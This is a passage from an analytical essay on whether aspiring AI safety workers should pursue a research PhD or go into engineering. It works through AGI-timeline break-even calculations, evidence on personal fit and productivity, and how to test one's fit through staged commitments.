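Lawsen accepted the point but said he had also left out many considerations on the other side. Work after AI arrives is probably worth something. People working shortly before it arrives will know better what they are dealing with. Research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction.

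Three further omissions affect the ratio, again with a five-year median and no student output. If one student in four never finishes and achieves nothing, the ratio rises to 2.32, though most people who leave a PhD presumably do something useful afterwards. If AI makes engineers redundant after a median of four years and researchers after five, it falls to 1.35. If the PhD takes six years instead of five, it rises to 2.

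The formula supports the reader's other point, that moving a median from 25 years to 20 hardly matters for this decision, while the chance of AI within ten years matters a lot. The ratio is 1.12 for a 25-year median and 1.15 for a 20-year median, but cutting the median from five years to three raises it from 1.74 to 2.52. Lawsen's title was a reasonable summary for someone with a long timeline, but it is poor advice for someone who expects AI within five years.

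### Kidd's plan for each year

A break-even ratio compares only two careers, while most people have more options. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Kidd suggested a procedure for choosing among them:

1. Write down how likely you think it is that human-level AI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. For each of those years, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of it.
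3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its year, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

In mathematics, "argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. Kidd had inexperienced newcomers in mind, and for them the plan for 2032 can have the higher expected value even if 2027 looks more likely.

This procedure can miss the best plan, though. Suppose the probabilities are 30%, 40% and 30%, and someone writes three specialised plans, each of which does 10 units of good if AI arrives in its own year and none otherwise. The 2032 plan has the highest expected value of the three, 0.4 × 10 = 4. But a plan that does 6 units of good whichever of the three years AI arrives in has an expected value of 6. Nobody following the steps has a reason to write that flexible plan, because they write each plan as if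 the arrival date were certain.

| Plan | AI in 2027 (30%) | AI in 2032 (40%) | AI in 2042 (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2027 only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| For 2032 only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| For 2042 only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Flexible | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The flexible plan might be a research engineering job on a team that lets its engineers design experiments. An engineer there can contribute quickly, and also builds research judgement in case there turns out to be more time before human-level AI.

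Real plans are seldom as specialised as the ones in the table. If the 2027 plan would still do 5 units of good in 2032 and 2 in 2042, its expected value is 5.6, nearly as much as the flexible plan's. Kidd's readers can fix most of the problem by scoring every plan in every year, not only the year it was written for, and by adding at least one mixed plan to the list.

Kidd presented the method as a rough one. He had thought about it for a few hours and written it up in half an hour, and the "~" in the title stands for "roughly". He suggested that people who are risk-averse about their own impact should blend the three plans, or set a minimum for what they would achieve if AI came in 2027. But the flexible plan in the table has the highest expected value, so people who don't mind risk should consider blending too.

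Kidd also warned people not to adjust their probabilities to justify the plan they already like. He told them to revisit the exercise often and said they could add more dates if they wanted. One reader who expected AI within five years asked why he had chosen those three dates, and Kidd answered that they were a sensible default based on what the community thought. Because 2027 is now less than a month away, someone starting a career today would do better to use 2028, 2032 and 2042.

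### Levin's master's degree

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin works through a similar choice and gets a different answer each time he adds a consideration. His example is a master's in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. He assumes the degree makes the graduate 40% more effective each year than someone who went straight into an entry-level policy job, until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their CV matters more.

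Levin first assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, so someone who skips the degree works for seven years and a graduate works for five. If each of the graduate's years counts 1.4 times as much, the two paths are equal, since 5 × 1.4 = 7. Levin then assigns a probability to arrival in each four-year period, roughly matching American presidential terms, and the degree comes out slightly ahead. As in Lieberum's case, the chance of a late arrival favors training first.

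The next step is to estimate when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than when AI will arrive. Levin expects some of these decisions before the big milestones and others after them, so AI's arrival isn't a simple deadline. He uses rough shares endorsed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. By studying until the end of 2028, the student misses the first 15 points. The degree then adds 40% to their effect on the next 45 points, a gain of 18 points, which is more than the 15 they missed.

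Finally, Levin weights the periods by leverage, based on the usual arguments that early work counts for more. He makes work before 2029 count three times as much as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. After he rescales the total to 100%, the period before 2029 has 44% of the weight, the next two have 24% and 19%, and everything after 2036 has 13%. The student now gives up 3 × 15 = 45 points to gain the same 18, so the degree is a much worse choice. The degree would have to double the graduate's yearly impact to break even.

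| What Levin takes into account | Verdict on the degree |
|---|---|
| One arrival date, the end of 2033 | Tie |
| A probability for each period | Barely worth it |
| The importance of decisions in each period | Worth it, by 18 to 15 |
| Importance and leverage | Not worth it, by 45 to 18 |

Levin says his leverage weights may well be completely wrong. He adapted them from an internal 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. He doesn't conclude that nobody should get a master's, though he is on a four-year leave from his own and will probably not go back.

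Even if they overstate the value of early work, the degree has the lower expected value as long as work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work, since 1.2 × 15 = 18. This holds even if we accept MacAskill and Taylor's argument that short timelines aren't obviously higher-leverage. Their Forethought note sets a threshold of 1.3 to 1.5 for favouring 2027 over 2035, and dividing Levin's weight of 3 by that threshold still leaves at least 2. The degree has the higher expected value only if most of the case for early leverage is wrong.

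The example is about a two-year policy degree, so its conclusion doesn't carry over to a PhD in machine learning. A technical PhD takes more than twice as long, but the student can do useful research along the way, and the benefits probably last beyond 2036. The weights can still inform Lieberum's choice. Suppose he starts in January 2027, each period's importance is spread evenly over its years, and both careers continue after 2036. The break-even ratio is 1.40 with the importance shares alone and 2.04 with the leverage weights added. The leverage weights considerably increase the ratio the PhD needs, but a student who expects to be more than twice as useful in research as in engineering should still do it.

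### Objections to calculating at all

People who care about their chance of having some impact, and not only about the average, may reject these results. If the median time until human-level AI is five years and a researcher does twice as much good a year as an engineer, the researcher does the equivalent of 7.2 years of engineering on average, and the engineer does 6.3. But the researcher has an even chance of finishing training too late, so their median impact is zero, ignoring work done as a student. The engineer has only about a 13% chance of not getting started in time.

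Someone who considers four times the impact only twice as valuable would need a ratio of 3.03 (1.74 squared) to choose the PhD.

This kind of caution makes sense for money, because a person's tenth million is worth less to them than their first. It makes much less sense for safety work, where one person's contribution is a tiny part of the total and the world gains about as much from the tenth unit of work as from the first. Ord told Wiblin that people imagine how foolish they will feel if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that this regret wouldn't show they had made the wrong decision. He is right, though motivation still matters. A reader of Kidd's post imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact if AI came late but thought it seven times as likely to come early. Planning for late AI then has an expected value about 14% higher, but spending years on a plan you expect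 to fail could easily reduce your effort by more than that.

A more serious problem is that many people might do the same calculation and make the same choice. Suppose 100 newcomers are choosing. The first extra researcher adds 12 units of good and the first extra engineer adds 10, and each further person in a role adds 0.1 less than the one before. If everyone compares 12 with 10 and chooses research, they add about 700 units. If 60 choose research and 40 choose engineering, they add about 860.

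Kidd told his readers to consider this, and one pointed out that if everyone left to do a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime. The solution is to compare the marginal value of each path given what other newcomers are likely to choose, which is harder to estimate. Ord argues that the community should make sure somebody is working on every plausible timeframe, while each person specialises. Kidd runs MATS in a similar way. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it resembled an index fund, backing many approaches while giving extra attention to the years before 2033.

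The best way to divide the community among timelines depends on more than how likely each one is. The reader who argued with Lawsen suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, it might be best to put about 70% of people on short timelines and 15% on each of the others. A second reader thought that shorter timelines should mean people need to be better suited to a PhD before doing one. Lawsen doubted that deciding the community's allocation first and then assigning people to it was a good way to use talent. But the bar for doing a PhD would rise without central planning if everyone applied a higher break-even ratio to their own choice.

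The last objection is that people make up the inputs, which is true of nearly every number here, including those from experts. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and that his guesses were fairly unstable. If we convert both probabilities to constant yearly chances, this update raises the break-even ratio from about 1.3 to 1.7.

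Made-up inputs can also be biased. A student who enters zero for their impact if AI comes soon will almost certainly get an answer that favors a PhD. One of Kidd's readers had talked to many aspiring researchers who chose a PhD because they thought they would have almost no impact in that case. The reader thought they badly underestimated what they could do, particularly outside research.

The formulas are more useful for working backwards, to find how many times more valuable a student's research would have to be than their engineering for the two paths to come out equal. A student can't measure whether their own ratio is 1.6 or 2.3, but they may well be able to tell whether it is about five or about one. Either answer settles the choice for most of the medians in the first table. If the ratio is somewhere in between, the calculation mainly helps show which guess deserves more work.

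### Which input flips the answer

To find that guess, we can start with the case where the researcher does twice as much good a year, the median is five years, and a student produces nothing. Research then has the higher expected value, 7.2 to 6.3. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, for engineering to equal research.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the two tie |
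|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of research, compared with engineering | 2 | 1.74 |
| Median arrival | 5 years | 4 years |
| Time to become a useful researcher | 5 years | 6 years |
| Chance of finishing the PhD, if dropouts achieve nothing | 100% | 87% |
| Extra value of doing the same work a year earlier | 0% | 3.5% |

All of these changes are small, so a margin of 7.2 to 6.3 doesn't justify a confident decision. Relative to each input's plausible range, the result is most sensitive to the last one. If the value of one more person falls at the same rate as the field grows, 21% a year, the same work is worth 21% more when done a year earlier. That is six times the change needed to reverse the result. Levin's example is sensitive to the same input, since a leverage weight of 1.2 is enough to reverse it and he used 3.

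Counting the student's work before graduation keeps research ahead over a much wider range of discounts for late work. If the student does 30% of a researcher's work from the first year, research stays ahead as long as doing the same work a year earlier adds less than about 19% to its value. That threshold is just below the field's growth rate, so the two careers come out almost equal on these inputs, and which one is better depends on how much the student discounts late work.

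If supervisors are still scarce in 2032, that discount may be well below 21% for a researcher, and the PhD would have the higher expected value by a fair margin. Engineering has the higher expected value if AI agents or experienced engineers have taken over that supervision by then, because the full discount applies. Someone torn between the two paths would therefore learn more by asking research leads whom they expect to need in 2032 than by estimating whether the median is five years or six, which changes the basic ratio only from 1.74 to 1.59.

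## Personal fit and the chance to change course

With a median of five years, a PhD pays off only if a year of someone's research does 1.74 times as much good as a year of their engineering. Part of that ratio depends on the roles and part on the person. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines personal fit as how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. This gives

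value of a person's year = average value of the role × personal fit.

If the average researcher and the average engineer are equally valuable, someone with a fit of 1.5 for research and 0.75 for engineering does twice as much good a year in research. On the constant-chance model, the PhD is the better choice for them if the median is more than four years away. If they would do only 1.5 times as much good in research, the median has to be at least 6.8 years away, and if they would do three times as much, 2.5 years is enough. Fit can therefore justify a PhD even when the median is fairly early, but a median of one year would require them to do 16 times as much good in research, which is true of hardly anyone.

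The forum entry *Personal fit* adds that when people can coordinate, they should consider who else could do each job. Suppose Ana has a fit of 1.5 for research and 1.3 for engineering, while Ben has 1.4 and 0.7. If Ana takes the research post because she is the better researcher, they produce 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 units. If they swap, they produce 1.3 + 1.4 = 2.7.

### How unequal scientists are

Few people could have a fit of 2 or 3 unless people in the same job differ a great deal. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) counted the papers that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of each of 54 fields from January 2000 to June 2009. In every field, the counts were closer to a power law, in which a few people produce a large share of the total, than to a bell curve.

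A reply, *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that much of this inequality came from how performance was measured. A fair measure has to include both weak and strong performers, for example, and compare people in similar jobs. When measures came closer to meeting such conditions, a bell curve fitted better. The journal counts do badly on both points because they leave out everyone who published nothing in those journals and give every co-author full credit, so the head of a large laboratory can collect far more papers than a student who works just as well.

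*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates researchers' productivity from a survey instead of counting their papers. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Those who would give up a lot for funding presumably expect to achieve a lot with it. Within broad fields, the estimated productivity of a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times that of one at the 10th. Comparing researchers within narrower fields and adjusting for other differences reduced the ratio to 29. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds because they rest on researchers' beliefs about themselves and on hypothetical choices. The estimates also can't separate ability from accumulated advantages, such as a well-known laboratory.

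Luck makes past success a poor guide too. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that a person's biggest hit was equally likely to be any work in their career, but that some people's work had consistently more impact than others'. In its model, that lasting difference comes from ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) showed that the same pattern could arise without any difference in talent if scientists copied citations from one another's reference lists. Earlier studies of repeated misprints in citations had suggested that about 80% of citations are copied this way.

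80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of the research, concluded that scientists' future output will probably be very unequal, though less so than their past output suggests. The clearest evidence is that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of workers produce only about a quarter of the output.

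### The dispute over the tenfold programmer

Many programmers believe that the best of them are ten times as productive as the rest. The idea goes back to an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in the late 1960s. According to Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, the slowest professional took about 20 times as long as the fastest to write a program and over 25 times as long to debug it.

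*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) points out that the experiment had only 12 participants. Its purpose was to compare two ways of using a computer. The most quoted ratio, 28 to 1, compares one programmer who needed 170 hours in machine language with another who needed six in a higher-level language on a more convenient system. In *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, Guzdial cites a critic who compared like with like and found a ratio of only about 5 to 1. Guzdial adds that later studies didn't control for training, so they may have compared veterans with beginners.

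A larger study is more useful for a career decision. *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) argues against the idea that some programmers are inherently far better than others. A blog version, *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), gives the details. In the study, 494 people, mostly professionals, each wrote the same ten programs in C during a training course. On a single program, the slowest could take up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten, half of the programmers were within a factor of two of one another. About half of the variation in time came from the same person being fast on one program and slow on another.

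The assignments were routine, and the study left out anyone who didn't finish all ten, which probably makes programmers look more alike than they are. The course also ended years before AI agents could write such programs. A Google vice president once said that a top engineer was worth 300 times the average, and cited Gmail as a service that one person had started. He was talking about value, not speed, and much of that value comes from deciding what to build. If agents take over the routine code, engineers may differ as much as researchers do, for the same reason.

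### How well anyone can predict fit

These differences matter only to students who can predict where they will fall. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reassessed decades of research on how well employers' tests predict job performance. Earlier reviews had overcorrected for the fact that employers see how well people perform only if they hire them.

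| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Low estimate (about nine in ten settings do better) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers planned questions about the job, predict performance better on average than work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job. But the predictive power of work samples varies less from one setting to another. Both methods predict performance better than an informal chat. Even so, the correlation between work samples and job performance is 0.33, which accounts for only 11% of the variation in performance.

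The table doesn't include self-assessment. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* treats the unstructured interview as the closest equivalent to going with your gut. The comparison is rough, because people know themselves far better than an interviewer does but also have more reason to judge themselves favorably.

A rough calculation shows how much a test result should change someone's plans. Suppose output is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If test scores have a correlation of *r* with that logarithm, someone who scores *z* standard deviations above average has an expected fit of

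exp(*r*σ*z* − *r*²σ²/2).

The 29-to-1 ratio among professors implies a σ of about 1.31, and the factor of two among programmers implies about 0.51.

| Test result | Expected fit for research | Expected fit for programming |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, correlation 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 90th percentile, correlation 0.4 | 1.71 | 1.27 |
| 90th percentile, perfect test | 2.27 | 1.69 |

Someone with an average score has a fit below 1 because a few exceptional people pull up the mean. Someone at the 90th percentile on a research test and average on a programming test has a ratio of 1.71/0.98, or 1.74, which is exactly the ratio needed with a five-year median. Since 29 to 1 is an upper bound, the true ratio is probably lower. So one good test result isn't enough to justify a PhD for someone with a five-year median, unless the average researcher is also worth more than the average engineer or the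 student can do useful work before graduating.

### Four tests of fit

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the least demanding test of fit and moving to a more demanding one only if the answer is still unclear. The sequence starts with a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree. A reader of *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* gave similar advice about research in particular, because many people find a PhD lonely and unproductive.

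| Test | Time needed | What it tests best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a major library | 2–4 weeks | Engineering in large, unfamiliar code | Choosing a question |
| Replicating a safety paper | About a month | Building and debugging experiments | Judging whether the paper was worth writing |
| A fellowship | 3–4 months, plus the wait | Research under a mentor | Working without one |
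| Applying to employers and PhD programmes at once | A few weeks of effort over several months | Whether anyone would take you | Why they said no |

Jones's test of fixing a serious bug is a work sample, and Nichols's results suggest how many bugs to try. If half of the variation comes from the task and the day, the result of a single fix depends as much on those as on the programmer. Over four fixes, they account for only a fifth of the variation in people's averages. An applicant in 2026 should also use an agent for some of the fixes, since engineers now work that way, and ask an experienced engineer to review the agent's mistakes.

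A replication tests research taste only if it goes beyond the original paper. In the last week, the student could design a follow-up experiment, write down the expected result and then run the experiment. A researcher who reads the proposal can say whether they would have spent a week on it. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five such opinions, because any one expert may be wrong. It also suggests paying more attention to how quickly someone improves than to their current level. This suits new graduates especially well, since Sackett and colleagues note that work samples aren't generally suitable for jobs whose skills people learn after being hired.

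Applying widely is useful because employers have seen many candidates succeed and fail. But a rejection from a very selective programme is only weak evidence of poor fit. Suppose 10% of applicants would do excellent work, and a programme makes offers to 30% of those and 3.3% of the rest, or about 6% overall. An offer raises an applicant's chance of being excellent from 10% to 50%, while a rejection lowers it only to about 7%.

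### Moving between the roles

Nobody seems to have published how many safety engineers become researchers, or how many researchers become engineers. Most of the familiar examples, such as the engineers who led the GPT-3 paper, are people who moved from engineering to research. They all succeeded, so their careers show that the move is possible but not how often it works.

Moving from engineering to research is probably easiest on a team where engineers already design experiments. An engineer there can propose a small study, run it and then take on a larger one, without applying for a new job. The move is much harder for someone maintaining a monitoring system, who may have no research to show after three years. They could still apply for a PhD, but they would need references from people who had seen them do research.

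A researcher who has built their own experiments can plausibly become a research engineer. Production engineering jobs are harder to get because employers ask for years of software experience, which a doctorate doesn't replace. A theorist who has written little code would have to learn software engineering from the beginning. Moving from engineering to research looks somewhat easier for engineers who have worked closely with experiments. A research engineering job keeps more options open than either a purely theoretical PhD or a pure infrastructure job.

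Even a successful move can hurt someone's performance. One study found that star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after another firm poached them, which suggests that their old teams had contributed to their success. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of a major AI safety funder, argues that it is easier to take a skill to a new cause than to become excellent at a different skill. So even someone unsure that AI safety is the right cause should choose carefully between research and engineering.

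### If no safety job follows

Software engineering used to be a very safe fallback. In 2026 it still is for experienced engineers, but much less so for new graduates.

The best evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used American payroll records from ADP to compare jobs that AI affects a lot with jobs it affects little, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most affected jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment had stayed stable. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. The same economists later put the gap at 19%, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026).

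Software shows the same division. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that American software listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs, while young developers' employment had fallen by 20%. Still, most computing graduates find work. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) reported that the unemployment rate among recent graduates was about 7.1%, partly because so many students had enrolled during the boom. Smaller businesses that want help with AI are hiring more of these graduates. One sent hundreds of applications without success, then got a job at a civil engineering firm after showing a group project at a conference.

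There is much less evidence on how AI has affected early-career academics. In any case, a student who starts a PhD in 2027 won't need a fallback until about 2032, and hiring figures from 2026 are a poor guide to hiring at universities or software companies by then. A funded PhD at least provides several years of paid work while entry-level hiring is weak. But if AI overtakes human researchers before the student finishes, the degree may be worth little as a fallback.

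The fallback is therefore a strong argument for engineering only when someone already has engineering experience. A new graduate who chooses engineering because it seems safer is entering the part of the market that has shrunk.

### Exploring for 1/*e* of the available time

Another reader of *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggested a rule for how long to keep testing. Their median estimate was 15 years until AI could kill everyone, and they thought they should explore for 1/*e* of that time (about 37%), or five and a half years, before committing.

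They immediately saw that they didn't know when the exploring had begun. If it included their earlier work as a software engineer, they had used four years out of 19 and had about three left. If it also included their computer science degree, they had used eight out of 23 and had less than one left.

The rule comes from a puzzle about hiring. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can rank each one only against those already seen, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer wins only by hiring the best candidate. The best strategy is to reject everyone in an initial share *x* of the interviews, then hire the first candidate who ranks above all the earlier ones.

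Suppose time runs from 0 to 1 and the best candidate arrives at time *t*, after *x*. The employer hires them if the best of the earlier candidates came before *x*, which has a probability of *x*/*t*. Adding this up over every *t* from *x* to 1 gives the chance of hiring the best candidate, −*x* ln *x*. This is highest when *x* = 1/*e*, or 37%, and the chance is then also 37%.

Hardly any of this fits the choice between research and engineering:

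- There are only two or three serious options, and a student can try the most promising one first.
- People can often go back to an option they passed over.
- The second-best career is worth much more than nothing.
- Nobody knows how much time is available.
- A career chosen late leaves fewer years in which to do any good.

If we change only the last assumption and make the prize proportional to the time left when the employer hires, the expected prize becomes −*x* ln *x* − *x* + *x*². That is highest when *x* is about 0.20, so someone with 15 years would explore for three years instead of five and a half. The best exploration period is probably much shorter still, because people can go back to earlier options and have only a few to choose from. Uncertainty about the date also makes it hard to justify exploring for any fixed share of the remaining time.

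Some evidence supports exploring before committing. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) traced the research topics of 20,040 scientists, and also covered artists and film directors. Scientists' bursts of highly cited work were 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when a period of varied work gave way to a narrow focus. Neither exploring nor focusing raised the likelihood without the other. But a scientist who finds something promising will naturally concentrate on it, so the discovery may cause the focus. The study also concerned topics within a career, and has no figure for how many years to spend deciding between careers.

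### When a test is worth the delay

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a student with a five-year median thinks there is a 40% chance that a year of their research would be worth three times a year of their engineering, and a 60% chance that the two would be worth the same. The average ratio is 1.8, just above the 1.74 they need, so without more information they choose the PhD. The PhD is worth the equivalent of 6.5 years of engineering, compared with 6.3 for going straight into engineering.

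Suppose a three-month project gives the right answer 75% of the time, whatever that answer is. After a good result, the expected ratio rises to 2.33 and the student does the PhD. After a bad one, it falls to 1.36 and the student becomes an engineer. This plan is worth 7.2 years on average. The delay to either career reduces that to 7.0, which is still about 8% more than choosing the PhD now. The student would gain from the test even if it took nine months. If they would do the PhD whatever the result, the three-month delay reduces the value by about 3% with no benefit, unless the project is useful in itself.

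One of Kidd's readers noticed that his procedure leaves out the value of gaining new evidence. Someone who plans as if they knew when AI would arrive sees no value in learning more about the date, or about how much good they could do if AI arrived at some other time. Reviewing a plan every few months won't help much if the plan produces no new evidence. A year on a team that lets someone propose experiments reveals far more about their research judgement than a year of coursework.

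80,000 Hours suggests that people stop deliberating when their best guess no longer changes or the time they set aside has run out, even if the choice still feels uncertain.

### A plan with review dates

One example is a master's student who finishes in August 2027, has a median estimate of five years until human-level AI, and leans slightly towards research. The student applies for research engineering jobs and safety-related PhDs at the same time, and writes down in advance what would change the plan.

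| Review | Evidence by then | What the student will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | Four library fixes, one replication with a follow-up experiment, five outside opinions, any offers | Take the PhD only if a safety researcher would supervise it and at least four of the five think the follow-up was worth running; otherwise take the engineering job |
| 1 September 2028, if an engineer | A year's work on the team | Apply for research posts or a PhD if the team has run two experiments the student proposed |
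| 1 September 2028, if a PhD student | A year's research | Apply for safety engineering jobs if no safety researcher outside the group has found the work useful |
| Any time | A large change in timelines | If the median falls below three years, start no training that takes more than a year |

If no safety offer has arrived by May, the student applies for a fellowship and for ordinary software jobs, and moves the first review to November. The thresholds are arbitrary, and the student can adjust them before the evidence comes in. Adjusting them afterwards defeats their purpose, because someone a year into a PhD can nearly always think of a reason to stay another year.
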